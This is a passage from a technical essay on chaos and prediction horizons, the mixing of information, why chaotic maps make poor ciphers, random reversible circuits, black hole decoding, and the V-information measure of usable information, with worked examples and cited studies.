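The second ball then hits the third, and the error grows by the same factor again. With balls of radius 3 cm spaced 30 cm apart, the factor is 5. An error of one millionth of a radian grows to about 0.4 radians after eight collisions and 2 radians after nine. By then, knowing the direction of the shot doesn't help predict where the next ball will go. Wentworth notes that errors grow most slowly in a line of head-on collisions, and faster when balls meet at random angles.

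In air, a molecule travels nearly 200 times its own diameter between collisions, so each collision multiplies an error in the molecule's direction by close to 200. An error of 10⁻²² radians would grow to roughly one radian after about ten collisions, which take less than two billionths of a second.

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If two states start a small distance δ(0) apart, then after a time t

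δ(t) ≈ δ(0) · e^(λt).

For the doubling map λ is ln 2, or 0.69 per step, and for the line of billiard balls it is ln 5, or 1.61 per collision. Setting δ(t) equal to the largest error that a forecaster can tolerate, and solving for t, gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) · ln(tolerance / initial error).

With an initial error of 2⁻⁵⁰ and a tolerance of 1/2, the horizon for the doubling map is 49 steps. For the billiard balls, with an initial error of one millionth and a tolerance of 1 radian, the horizon is 8.6 collisions. Because the horizon grows logarithmically with precision, each tenfold improvement in the player's aim adds only about 1.4 collisions.

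The exponent is an average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes a system whose error changes by factors of 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 over five steps. The error ends up 32 times as large, an average factor of 2 per step, even though it shrank at the third step. A forecaster who knows where a system's errors shrink can sometimes predict further ahead than the average suggests. Strictly, the formula applies only to infinitesimal errors, and the growth must stop once the error is as large as the system.

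Exponential growth alone doesn't make a system chaotic either. If a colony of cells doubles every hour, an error of ten cells in the first count grows to 10,240 after ten hours. But a count that starts 1% off stays 1% off, which is good enough for most purposes. Chaotic systems also fold the motion back into a bounded region, so the growing error eventually covers the whole range of possible values. Mathematicians and scientists have not agreed on an exact definition of chaos, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every proposed definition has counterexamples.

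A related quantity, Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, measures how quickly a system produces information that an observer could not predict. To calculate it, one divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and records which cell the system occupies at each step. The entropy rate of this record is the average number of new bits per step for someone who has seen the whole record so far. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the highest rate any choice of cells can give. For the doubling map it is 1 bit per step, reached by dividing the range at 1/2. For many smooth systems it equals the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents.

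The doubling map can keep producing new bits because it reads out the digits of a starting number that has infinitely many of them. A pseudorandom generator has no such supply, because all its output comes from a short seed.

### Where the information goes

The doubling map deletes a digit at every step, so nobody can run it backwards. But the laws that govern colliding balls are reversible, so their motion destroys no information. Why, then, do predictions get worse?

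The baker's map is a reversible version of the doubling map. It acts on a point (x, y) in a square and moves the leading digit of x to the front of y instead of deleting it. Geometrically, it stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and stacks the two halves, much as a baker might work dough.

Suppose an observer knows the first 25 digits of x and the first 25 of y. The point then lies in a square of area 2⁻⁵⁰. After 25 steps, the observer knows the first 50 digits of y and none of x. After 35 steps, ten unmeasured digits precede those 50. The point could now be anywhere in 1,024 thin strips spread evenly over the whole square, but their total area is still 2⁻⁵⁰. The observer has as much information about the state as before, but all of it now concerns digits too far back to affect any coarse measurement, such as whether the point is in the left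 or right half.

Wentworth gives the same account of the billiard table. The player starts out knowing a lot about the leading digits of each position and velocity and almost nothing about the digits far behind them. Collisions mix these digits, so the player then knows a lot about the combination but very little about either part, like someone who has been told that two hidden coins match but not which side is up.

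*Irreversibility and the Arrow of Time* (2022) calls a process irreversible if it is impossible for all practical purposes to run it backwards. It suggests that in a deterministic and reversible world, an infinitely clever mind that could compute every process would find no arrow of time. For the baker's map, that mind would also need to know all the digits of the system's state.

### What stays predictable

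The mixing does not hide the total energy. On the frictionless table it never changes, so a player who knows it to within 1% at the start still knows it to within 1% after a million collisions. Outside disturbances can add some uncertainty, but the collisions do not amplify it.

These quantities also describe an ideal gas, a simplified model in which molecules behave much like billiard balls. Given the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the container, the best long-range forecast treats every compatible microscopic state as equally likely. Pressure, temperature and volume give an equivalent description. Three numbers replace some 10²⁴ positions and velocities. For Wentworth this is the model case of a natural abstraction, because chaos makes nearly everything about the gas useless for long-range prediction, leaving only a small summary.

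The same can happen across space. When two people talk, the chaotic motion of the air between them wipes out any trace of individual molecules in the speaker's throat, but the larger vibrations of the sound reach the listener.

Long-run statistics are also predictable. From nearly every starting point, a trajectory of the doubling map spends half its time in each half of the range. Someone who can't predict the leading digit at step 1,000 can still be confident that about half of the first 1,000 leading digits will be ones. This confidence comes from knowing the rule, and the statistics reveal almost nothing about the start because almost all starting points share them. By contrast, a gas's energy distinguishes a container that started hot from one that started cold.

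Like the Telephone theorem, chaos doesn't guarantee that the summary will be small, and it doesn't account for every human concept. For example, people can sensibly call a document about an ancient event "accurate" even if all the other evidence has vanished and its accuracy makes no predictable difference to the future. Wentworth agrees that physical chaos cannot explain such cases, but expects the broader idea of information relevant far away to cover them once it includes people's models of other models.

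### Noise, precision and computing power

A long-range forecast can fail because of noise, insufficient precision or insufficient computing power. Any of these may leave guesses no better than chance, but the remedies differ.

| Cause of failure | Example | What would restore the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Air molecules jostle the billiard balls during play | A record of every disturbance |
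| Missing precision | A measurement of 50 digits stops short of the 51st | More digits of the starting state |
| Missing computing power | Half A of the generator's output determines half B | A faster algorithm or far more time |

If a random disturbance of about 2⁻⁵⁰ shifts the state of the doubling map at every step, even someone who knows the exact starting number can no longer predict the leading digit after about 50 steps. In this case, the mutual information between the start and the later states falls, and the Telephone theorem describes what happens to it. Chaos speeds up the loss by amplifying each disturbance, so even very weak noise is enough to cause it.

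When precision is the problem, the starting state still determines the outcome, but the observer hasn't measured it precisely enough to predict that outcome. Predicting the doubling map for a million steps takes a million digits. For a smooth chaotic system with a few variables, the number of digits and the amount of arithmetic both grow only polynomially with the length of the forecast. Computing power is therefore seldom the limit in simple chaotic systems. An observer with exact data could compute the forecast, but in practice nobody can measure anything to a million digits. Large systems such as the weather are harder to classify because forecasters face all three problems at once.

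Physicists also use the language of cryptography for information that stays hidden regardless of computing power. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) defines crypticity as the difference between the information a process must store to run and the information its past and future observations share. In the paper's example, a process emits a random bit. After a 1 it emits another 1, and after a 0 it emits a second random bit and then a 1. If both random bits are fair, optimal prediction and reconstruction of the past together require about 2.12 bits of stored information, while past and future share only 1.25 bits. The remaining 0.88 bits are the crypticity. Someone who has seen the entire past can work out the state needed for prediction, but someone who sees only the future sometimes cannot, even with unlimited computing power, because different states can lead to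 the same observations. The paper describes this as encryption, but it is closer to the one-time pad than to AES because the observer lacks data.

### Why chaotic maps make poor ciphers

In his 1949 paper on secrecy, Shannon compared the mixing in a good cipher to rolling out and folding pastry dough, which is nearly a description of the baker's map. Designers have since proposed many ciphers based on chaotic maps. Typically the map's starting state and parameters serve as the secret key, and its output masks the message.

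The doubling map would make a hopeless cipher, because its leading digits are the digits of the key in order. An eavesdropper who saw 50 bits of the mask would have 50 bits of the key. The logistic map, x ↦ 4x(1 − x), looks more complicated and is a favourite in chaos-based designs, but a change of variable turns it into the doubling map. If x = sin²(πθ), then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ),

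so each step simply doubles θ. Whether x is above or below 1/2 shows whether the first two binary digits of θ differ. A run of such readings gives away the starting state one digit at a time.

This weakness arises because errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially but start small, so two similar keys produce similar output for the first few steps. An attacker can use that output to test a rough guess at the key and then refine it. In a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces output no closer to the correct output than a random key's. Designers of chaotic ciphers can discard the early output or add other operations to remove the similarity, but then the security depends on those choices as much as on the chaos.

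Another problem is that computers store numbers with limited precision. A program that runs the doubling map on a 53-bit number reaches exactly zero after 53 steps because no digits are left to bring forward. *Notions of Chaotic Cryptography* (2012) uses the term "pseudo chaos" for digital versions of chaotic systems, whose trajectories may differ from the true ones in many ways. *Some hints for the design of digital chaos-based cryptosystems* (2008) concludes from earlier attacks that designers need to study both these limits and the known ways of breaking ciphers.

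Chaos-based ciphers have a poor security record. According to *On the use of Dynamical Systems in Cryptography* (2024), only one has appeared at the main cryptography conferences, in 1991, and Biham broke it at the same conference. The paper calls the publication of insecure schemes "endemic" in the field and finds very few designs that appear to be secure. *Cryptanalysis and design for a family of plaintext-non-delayed chaotic ciphers* (2025) describes a single attack that breaks a class of chaos-based ciphers. Many designers had relied on statistical tests, but even an insecure cipher can pass these, because looking random to a fixed set of tests is a much weaker property than looking random to every efficient test.

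Even so, the doubling map can conceal something from a fast observer if one changes the question. Start it at exactly 1/p, where p is a large prime. After t steps the state is

(2ᵗ mod p)/p.

Repeated squaring gives this state quickly, even when t has a thousand digits. But for a suitably chosen thousand-digit p, someone who knows p and the exact state cannot feasibly find t, the number of steps that have passed, on an ordinary computer. Finding t is the discrete logarithm problem, on which Blum and Micali based their generator. With no noise or missing precision, the obstacle is purely computational, but it comes from arithmetic modulo p rather than from the growth of small errors.

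### Random reversible circuits

Colliding billiard balls amplify errors, but they can also compute. Fredkin and Toffoli showed in 1982 that collisions between ideal billiard balls can carry out any reversible computation if the balls are set up precisely enough. In principle, a billiard table could run AES, and the positions of the balls would hide information as well as AES does. Nobody would expect an ordinary table to do this by chance. But a simple, random, reversible process might scramble information as thoroughly as a designed cipher, a possibility researchers study with random reversible circuits.

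Such a circuit applies a long series of gates to n bits. A typical gate flips one of three bits if the other two satisfy a randomly chosen condition. Running the gates in reverse order undoes the computation, so the circuit is a permutation of the 2ⁿ possible strings. Two-bit gates would not be enough, because they can produce only permutations that are easy to describe with linear algebra.

Gowers (1996), in *An Almost m-wise Independent Random Permutation of the Cube*, showed that a fairly short random process of this kind produces a permutation that is approximately k-wise independent. A random permutation is ε-approximately k-wise independent if, for any k different inputs, the joint distribution of the outputs is within ε of what a completely random permutation would give. No test of those k outputs can then distinguish the two permutations with an advantage above ε, even with unlimited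 computing power.

Later work made the circuits shorter and simpler. In *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits*, He and O'Donnell (2024) put the bits in a line and allowed gates only between neighbours. Their circuits become k-wise independent at a depth (number of successive layers of gates) of about n·k², ignoring logarithmic factors. The dependence on n is the best possible for a line, because the first bit needs about n layers to influence the last. Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, reduced the depth to about √n·k³ by placing the bits on a two-dimensional grid. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) shows that about nk·log(1/ε) gates are enough, for error ε, if gates can also act on bits that aren't neighbours.

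These guarantees cover an attacker with unlimited computing power who sees only k input-output pairs. Cryptographic security must hold against an attacker with limited computing power who can request any polynomial number of pairs. The function x ↦ ax + b, with random a ≠ 0 and b in a finite field, meets the first standard for k = 2 but fails the second. It is perfectly pairwise independent, so two input-output pairs look completely random, but anyone can use those two pairs to solve for a and b and predict every further output.

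Gay and colleagues explain that pairwise independence still protects a cipher against two standard attacks, linear and differential cryptanalysis, and that k-wise independence rules out more attacks as k increases. To protect against every polynomial-time attacker this way, k would have to grow faster than any polynomial, which would make the circuits too large to use.

The security of a circuit of practical size must therefore depend on the observer's limited computing power. For example, a circuit of 100,000 random gates on 128 bits takes about 2.5 million bits to describe, because choosing the wires and the condition for each gate takes about 25 bits. Each input-output pair supplies up to 128 bits, so about 20,000 pairs should be enough for an observer with unlimited computing power to determine the permutation and predict every other output. A fast observer may be unable to do this, which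 would make the circuit much more like the generator than the doubling map.

Gowers conjectured that random reversible circuits, if deep enough, look completely random to every efficient observer. A proof would establish that one-way functions exist and that P ≠ NP, but the conjecture was still open as of October 2026, according to *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, 2026).

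*When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly* (Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro, 2025) disproved a 2004 conjecture by Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff that a permutation built from independent local steps is pseudorandom if it is 4-wise independent. In a local step, each output bit depends on only a few input bits. If true, the conjecture would have turned the results on k-wise independence directly into security proofs. The paper gives an explicit counterexample, and its method works for any fixed k. The counterexample uses specially designed steps, so it leaves open whether ordinary random circuits are secure.

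There is some evidence that reversible circuits can be hard to recognise. He and O'Donnell proved that if one-way functions exist, no efficient deterministic algorithm that can only query an n-bit permutation can decide whether a reversible circuit within a given polynomial size limit computes it. The result holds for any such limit of n³ gates or more. But the proof uses circuits that imitate a known cipher construction, and doesn't show that random reversible circuits are also hard to recognise.

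The October 2026 paper found a similar gap in quantum circuits. In its first construction, nearly every step applies a gate from the Clifford group, whose action ordinary computers can track efficiently, and roughly one step in n² applies a different kind of gate. After about n² log² n steps, no experiment that uses the circuit a fixed number of times can distinguish it from a completely random quantum operation with more than negligible advantage. But the circuit retains enough Clifford structure for an efficient algorithm to detect that structure with about log² n uses of the circuit.

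In physics, scrambling is the spread of local information over a whole system until local measurements no longer reveal it. The second construction is a circuit that is maximally scrambling by the usual entropy measures. On one particular input, though, it always produces a state with a simple pattern, which an efficient algorithm can learn from about n² uses of the circuit. A system can therefore be maximally scrambled without being pseudorandom. The conjecture proposed to replace the old one is that circuits of independent local gates should be pseudorandom once they imitate random operations on a number of uses proportional to n.

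### Decoding a black hole

Black holes may be the most extreme physical example of information that is present but cannot be efficiently extracted. Theory predicts that a black hole slowly evaporates by emitting Hawking radiation, and most physicists who work on the problem expect this radiation to carry out, in scrambled form, the information that fell in. Once the black hole has about half evaporated, each new piece of radiation should be almost fully entangled with the earlier radiation. Entanglement is a quantum correlation, and a particle that is fully entangled with one system cannot be entangled with another.

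Almheiri, Marolf, Polchinski and Sully used this restriction to construct a paradox. An observer, Alice, collects the early radiation, extracts from it the partner of the next outgoing particle, and then jumps into the black hole. According to ordinary physics near the horizon, the same outgoing particle should also be entangled with something just inside, so Alice would find it fully entangled with two systems at once. The four physicists concluded that the horizon may be a "firewall" of high-energy particles instead of ordinary space.

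Harlow and Hayden (2013), in *Quantum Computation vs. Firewalls*, replied that the black hole would evaporate before Alice could finish decoding. A simple black hole with entropy n evaporates in a time proportional to n^(3/2), whereas undoing a generic scrambling of n quantum bits takes exponential time. Aaronson's lecture notes, *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016), estimate that a black hole with the mass of the sun would last about 10⁶⁷ years and that the decoding would take something like 2^(10⁶⁷) years.

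Harlow and Hayden could not prove that real black holes are this hard to decode. They showed that an efficient decoder for every possible scrambling process would let quantum computers solve a large class of problems, SZK, that researchers believe they cannot solve efficiently. This leaves open whether an efficient decoder exists for real black holes. Aaronson later strengthened the argument by using one-way functions to construct a single hypothetical black hole that no efficient algorithm could decode.

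Brakerski (2022) showed in *Black-Hole Radiation Decoding is Quantum Cryptography* that hard-to-decode radiation is possible in this mathematical model if and only if certain basic tools of quantum cryptography exist. One such tool is a commitment scheme, in which someone fixes a value without revealing it and can later prove what it was. To build such radiation, Brakerski scrambles one half of an entangled pair with two random bits and includes commitments to those bits in the radiation. An observer with unlimited computing power can open the commitments and undo the scrambling. To an efficient observer, the radiation looks uncorrelated with the next particle, much as half A of the generator's output looks unrelated to half B. These quantum tools may exist even if one-way functions do not, so this kind of hiding could rest on a weaker assumption than ordinary encryption does.

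In *Black Hole Radiation Decoding in the Haar Random Oracle Model*, Cochran and Mantri (2026) avoided unproven assumptions by treating the black hole's dynamics as a random quantum operation that the observer can run forwards or backwards but cannot look inside. They counted how many times the observer must run it to recover one quantum bit from the radiation. If the remaining black hole has h quantum bits, and these are at most one sixteenth of the total, any fixed improvement over guessing takes a number of runs proportional to 2ʰ. For 20 quantum bits, 2ʰ is about a million, and for 100 it is about 10³⁰. An existing decoder matches this bound to within a constant factor. The bound may not hold for real black holes, because their dynamics might have structure that a decoder could exploit.

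An observer who held both the radiation and the remaining black hole would only need to run the evolution backwards once. Like the seed of the pseudorandom generator, the remaining black hole only shortens the computation.

Harlow and Hayden considered the objection that the information is still in the radiation, whether or not Alice can decode it. They replied that physicists already took into account what an observer can measure when describing black holes. Earlier work had proposed that a single description need not include two quantities if no observer could ever measure both. Harlow and Hayden extended this idea to quantities that no observer has the time or memory to compute. Their proposal applies to an observer who falls into the black hole. An observer who stays far away has enough time to finish the decoding and could in principle confirm that the information came out.

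## How is usable information measured?

By Shannon's measure, the disk in Lisbon holds 256 bits of information about the disk in Osaka. If each disk instead held a copy of the same random 256-bit file, the figure would still be 256 bits. Anyone in Lisbon could then read off the contents of the Osaka disk, but nobody can do this with the generator's output. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that separates the two cases. Their V-information is the amount by which X improves the best prediction of Y that can be made by a predictor from a chosen set V, called the predictive family. V might contain every program that finishes within a minute, every linear regression, or every neural network with a particular architecture.

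### Log loss and optional ignorance

The observer predicts Y by giving each possible value a probability. Their log loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability they gave to the value that occurred. The loss is 0.15 bits if p was 90%, 1 bit if it was 50%, and 3.32 bits if it was 10%.

A predictor f turns an input x into a probability distribution f[x] over the values of Y. It must also return a distribution, written f[∅], when there is no input. The V-entropy of Y, with and without X, is the smallest expected log loss that the family allows:

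H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](y)]

E is the average over the joint distribution of X and Y, and "inf" is the lowest value that predictors in V reach or come arbitrarily close to. The V-information from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The family V must satisfy a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a predictor in V outputs a distribution P, then V must also contain a predictor that outputs P whatever the input, and also when there is no input. This means the observer can always ignore X. Many machine-learning models meet the condition because setting some of their weights to zero disconnects the input.

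Without optional ignorance, a variable can seem to carry positive or even negative information about another variable unrelated to it. Suppose X and Y are separate fair coins, and the observer may give heads 50% when they have no input but must put 90% on Y matching X once they have seen X. Their expected loss rises from 1 bit to 1.74 bits, so X appears to contain −0.74 bits about Y. Suppose instead that Y lands heads nine times in ten, and the observer must give heads 50% without an input but may give it 90% after seeing X. Their expected loss falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so X appears to contain 0.53 bits about Y, even though the coins are still unrelated. Xu and colleagues prove that, with optional ignorance, V-information is never negative and is zero whenever X and Y are independent.

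A particular input can still make a prediction worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a pointwise version of the measure, which compares the two losses for one pair (x, y) at a time. Its average over all pairs is the ordinary V-information. If the best predictor without an input assigns the true answer a probability of 50%, and the best predictor with one assigns it 80%, the pointwise value is 0.68 bits. If the second predictor assigns it only 20%, the value is −1.32 bits, and the observer would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

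### Special cases

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. The expected log loss of any predictor f splits into two parts:

E[−log f[x](y)] = H(Y|X) + E[KL(P(Y|x) ‖ f[x])].

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictor's distribution is from the true one. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. An observer who can use any predictor can choose f[x] = P(Y|x), which makes the divergence zero and leaves only Shannon's H(Y|X). If the observer has a smaller family of predictors, the divergence may stay above zero.

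*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls this unavoidable excess the V-entropy gap. Writing G for the gap, the two measures of information are related by

I_V(X→Y) = I(X;Y) + G(Y) − G(Y|X).

Limits on the observer therefore have two opposing effects on V-information. They lower it by making X harder to use, and raise it by making Y look more random before X is seen. The disks show how large both effects can be. Suppose V contains all predictors that run in a feasible time, and AES output passes every fast test. Half B has 256 bits of entropy, but without an input a fast observer can do no better than treat it as a million coin tosses, so G(B) is 1,000,000 − 256 = 999,744 bits.

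| From | To | Mutual information | V-information for a fast observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit file | An identical copy | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| Half A | Half B | 256 bits | About 0 |
| The seed | Half B | 256 bits | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Half B | The seed | 256 bits | About 0, as far as anyone knows |

The seed's value far exceeds the mutual information because knowing the seed removes a million bits of apparent randomness, nearly all of which Shannon's measure does not count as random. V-information cannot exceed mutual information if the family predicts Y as well as possible without an input, since G(Y) is then zero. Classifiers usually meet this requirement because a network that outputs probabilities for a handful of labels can learn how common each label is. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes V-information as usually being no greater than mutual information in practice.

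V-entropies also don't add up the way Shannon entropies do. With Shannon entropy, H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X), and the order of the variables doesn't matter. For the fast observer, the sum is 256 + 0 bits if the seed comes first and about 1,000,000 + 256 bits if half B does. Xu and colleagues list the lack of such rules as a limitation of their framework, though they expect that some might hold for mathematically simple families.

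Other families yield familiar statistics. Suppose the observer predicts a number Y with a normal distribution whose variance is fixed at 1/2 and whose mean is a linear function of X. With natural logarithms, the log loss is then the squared error plus a constant. Without an input, the best mean is the average of Y, and the expected squared error is the variance of Y. With X, it is the variance left over after linear regression. The difference is

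I_V(X→Y) = R² · Var(Y),

where R², the coefficient of determination, is the fraction of the variance that the regression explains. If Y has several dimensions, the sum of their variances replaces Var(Y).

If the observer may instead use any normal distribution, but has no input, the V-entropy of Y is the entropy of the normal distribution with the same mean and variance as Y. This is the highest entropy that any distribution with that mean and variance can have. The observer can use only the mean and variance of Y, so a variable that takes only two values is as uncertain to them as a normally distributed variable with the same variance.

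### The exclusive-or of two bits

Let A and B be two independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The pair X = (A, B) determines Y, so the mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit.

Take V to be logistic regression, which adds up the inputs with adjustable weights and converts the total into a probability:

log-odds of Y = w₀ + w₁A + w₂B.

Among the four equally likely inputs, Y is 1 for (0,1) and (1,0) and 0 for (0,0) and (1,1). Raising B from 0 to 1 changes Y from 0 to 1 when A is 0, but from 1 to 0 when A is 1. A single weight on B cannot be positive in one case and negative in the other, and by symmetry the same is true of A. The expected loss is lowest at w₀ = w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the prediction is 50% for every input. The loss is then 1 bit with or without X, so the V-information is 0. Linear regression also explains none of the variance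 in Y, with an R² of 0.

Now add the product AB as a third input. Since

Y = A + B − 2AB,

a weighted sum of the three inputs reproduces Y exactly. The logistic model can set its log-odds to c(2A + 2B − 4AB − 1), which is c when Y is 1 and −c when Y is 0. As c grows, the loss approaches zero, and the V-information is 1 bit. R² likewise jumps from 0 to 1. The mutual information stays at 1 bit throughout, because anyone who has A and B already has their product.

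Zero V-information means only that no predictor in V can use any connection between the two variables. They may still be dependent, whereas zero mutual information would show that they are independent.

### Processing can make information usable

The product AB is a result of computing on X, and it raised the V-information from 0 to 1 bit. The data processing inequality rules this out for mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with messages encrypted under the public-key cipher RSA. In their example the public key is known, so an observer with unlimited computing power could compute the plain text from the encrypted text and the other way round. The two texts then have the same mutual information with any label Y, such as the topic of the message. Let V be a class of programs for analysing ordinary language, and let t be decryption. Such programs can often identify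 the topic of a plain text but get almost nothing from the encrypted one, so

I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0.

Image recognition is a more ordinary example. The early layers of a neural network turn pixels into features like edges and shapes, and a simple classifier can recognize images far better from these features than from the raw pixels. Xu and colleagues consider this a reason to prefer their measure in machine learning, where the purpose of a computation is often to make information easier to use.

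V-information has been described as "invalidating" the data processing inequality. This is a little strong, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and remains true. As *Data Checklist* notes, computing a feature creates no new information in Shannon's sense and only makes existing information more usable.

A version of the inequality holds for V-information if the observer can do the processing themselves. Suppose for every predictor f in V, the predictor that first applies t and then f also belongs to V. The observer can then predict from X anything they can predict from t(X), so I_V(t(X)→Y) cannot exceed I_V(X→Y). Polynomial-time predictors have this property for every polynomial-time t, because two polynomial-time computations in a row still take polynomial time. Logistic regression lacks it, since it cannot multiply A by B before adding.

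This means the choice of V needs care in the RSA example. If every message uses the same key, a decryption program with the private key written into it is fast, so it belongs to the family of all polynomial-time predictors even if nobody knows the program. Relative to that family, the encrypted messages contain plenty of usable information. The example works because the family of programs for analysing language doesn't include the decryption program. It would also work for the larger family if each message came with a new random key pair, since no single program could then contain all the private keys.

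### Prediction can be easier in one direction

Mutual information is symmetric, but V-information is not. Xu and colleagues argue that if h is a one-way function and V contains every polynomial-time predictor, then I_V(X→h(X)) is much greater than I_V(h(X)→X). The size of the difference depends on how much of its input h leaves readable. The generator in the table is close to the extreme case, with about a million usable bits from seed to output and none from output to seed.

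Finzi and colleagues point out that the 2020 paper does not explicitly prove either the asymmetry or the failure of the data processing inequality. For simple families, both can be proved without unproven assumptions. The exclusive-or shows that the inequality can fail. To show the asymmetry, let X be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let Y be 1 if X is one of the two middle values and 0 otherwise. The mutual information is 1 bit. Logistic regression on the number X cannot predict Y better than chance, because Y first rises and then falls as X increases, so I_V(X→Y) = 0. In the other direction, the natural counterpart is a model that gives each of the four values of X a score linear in Y and converts the scores into probabilities. It can assign 50% to each middle value when Y is 1 and 50% to each outer value when Y is 0. This halves the number of candidates, so I_V(Y→X) = 1 bit.

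Some methods for inferring cause and effect from data assume that it is usually easier to predict an effect from its cause than the cause from its effect. A symmetric measure cannot capture that difference, so a measure that depends on direction can be useful here.

### What a finite sample can establish

In practice nobody knows the joint distribution of X and Y, and researchers have to estimate information from samples. For mutual information this is very hard. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered every method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information. They required only that the bound be correct with 99% probability whatever the distribution. For any such method, any distribution and any N of at least 50, the bound comes out no higher than

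2 ln N + 5

with at least 96% probability. The units are nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. A million samples can therefore certify at most about 47 bits. To certify the 256 bits that the two disks share, one would need some 10³⁷ pairs of disks.

The proof resembles the birthday paradox. Suppose a thousand samples of X are all different. They could come from a source with more possible values than there are atoms on Earth, or from one with only ten million equally likely values, which would produce no repeats in a thousand draws about 95% of the time. The smaller source has about 23 bits of entropy, and the mutual information between X and any other variable cannot exceed the entropy of X. A method that must be right for every distribution has to allow for the smaller source.

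Popular estimators of mutual information also have problems, which Xu and colleagues review. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) trains a network to pick out the true partner of x from a batch of N candidates, and its estimate can never exceed log N. With batches of 128, the estimate cannot exceed 7 bits, even when the true value is higher. Another estimator, due to Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, has no such limit, but even with a perfectly trained network its variance is at least (e^I − 1)/N, where I is the true mutual information in nats. If I is 20 and N is a million, the standard deviation is at least 22, which is larger than I itself.

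V-information is easier to estimate because the observer's family is limited. The empirical V-information takes the lowest average loss on the sample without X and subtracts the lowest average loss on the sample with X. Xu and colleagues prove that if the log-probabilities from predictors in V always lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|true I_V − empirical I_V| ≤ 4·R_N + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

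R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family's losses, a measure of how well the family can fit noise. To calculate it, one attaches a random sign, +1 or −1, to each of the N samples and finds the predictor whose losses best match those signs. R_N is the average strength of that match. It is low for a family with one predictor, which can match random signs only by luck, and high for a family that can memorise the sample.

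The proof bounds the largest gap, over all predictors in V, between a predictor's average loss on the sample and its expected loss. Replacing one data point changes an average by at most 2B/N, so the largest gap is rarely far above its expected value, which is at most 2R_N by a standard argument. If every predictor's average loss is close to its expected loss, the lowest average loss is also close to the lowest expected loss. V-information is the difference between two such minima, so the error in estimating it is at most the sum of their errors.

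For many families R_N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If B is 5 and δ is 0.01, the second term of the bound is 0.30 nats for 10,000 samples and 0.03 for a million. For linear predictors with bounded weights and bounded data, Xu and colleagues derive a bound in which the number of dimensions does not appear. Standard estimators of mutual information, by contrast, do badly in high dimensions.

The guarantee is consistent with McAllester and Stratos's result because it applies to V-information rather than mutual information. A large V-information does not prove that the mutual information is large, as the seed and half B show. McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating mutual information as the difference between two minimised log losses, which is essentially the formula for V-information with a neural network as the family. They warn that this estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound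 on the mutual information, but they find that it can give realistic values when guaranteed lower bounds stay tiny.

Xu and colleagues tested V-information by using it to reconstruct which variables influence which. The Chow–Liu algorithm connects variables in a tree and chooses the tree whose links have the largest total mutual information. Xu and colleagues replaced mutual information with V-information, which can change depending on which variable is used to predict the other, so they searched over directed trees. Their simulated data had 7 to 20 variables, each with ten dimensions. In the two simulations they highlight, V-information produced far fewer wrong links than CPC and two other neural estimators of mutual information at sample sizes from 10 to 5,000, even though the families of distributions used for prediction did not match those that generated the data. In one simulation, V-information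 with a family of normal distributions recovered the whole tree from only about 100 samples.

On a gene-network benchmark with 20 genes and 660 data points, a measure of usable information based on cubic polynomials identified which genes regulate which others better than four established estimators of mutual information. Part of the advantage may come from the measure being directional, since one gene can regulate another without the reverse being true.

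### Usable information between video frames

Xu and colleagues used the same method to measure how usable information changes with distance in time. They used Moving-MNIST, a collection of 10,000 videos, each 20 frames long, in which two handwritten digits drift with some randomness. They treated each frame as a variable, estimated the V-information between pairs of frames, and tested whether the tree-building algorithm could put the frames in order.

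The predictive family was PixelCNN++, a neural network that generates a picture one pixel at a time. It gives probabilities for each pixel based on the pixels before it and, in this case, on another frame of the video. The V-information fell as the two frames got further apart in the video, with some fluctuation at large distances. The resulting tree recovered the order of the frames perfectly.

Mutual information should also fall in these videos, because random changes in motion accumulate from frame to frame. To remove that effect, Xu and colleagues made a second version in which the digits move deterministically. According to the paper, every pair of frames in this version has the same mutual information, whether they are one frame apart or nineteen, so the standard Chow–Liu algorithm, which relies on mutual information, cannot find the order. Using V-information instead, with PixelCNN++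 as the family, the algorithm still recovered the order of frames less than nine apart. V-information varied more irregularly with distance than in the random version, which the paper attributes to overfitting by PixelCNN++.

The claim of equal mutual information holds only if each frame determines all the others. A still picture shows where a digit is but not which way it is heading, so the direction and speed must be fixed in advance or evident from something else in the picture. Otherwise, a single frame leaves uncertainty about the rest of the video, and part of the decline could be a loss of Shannon information.

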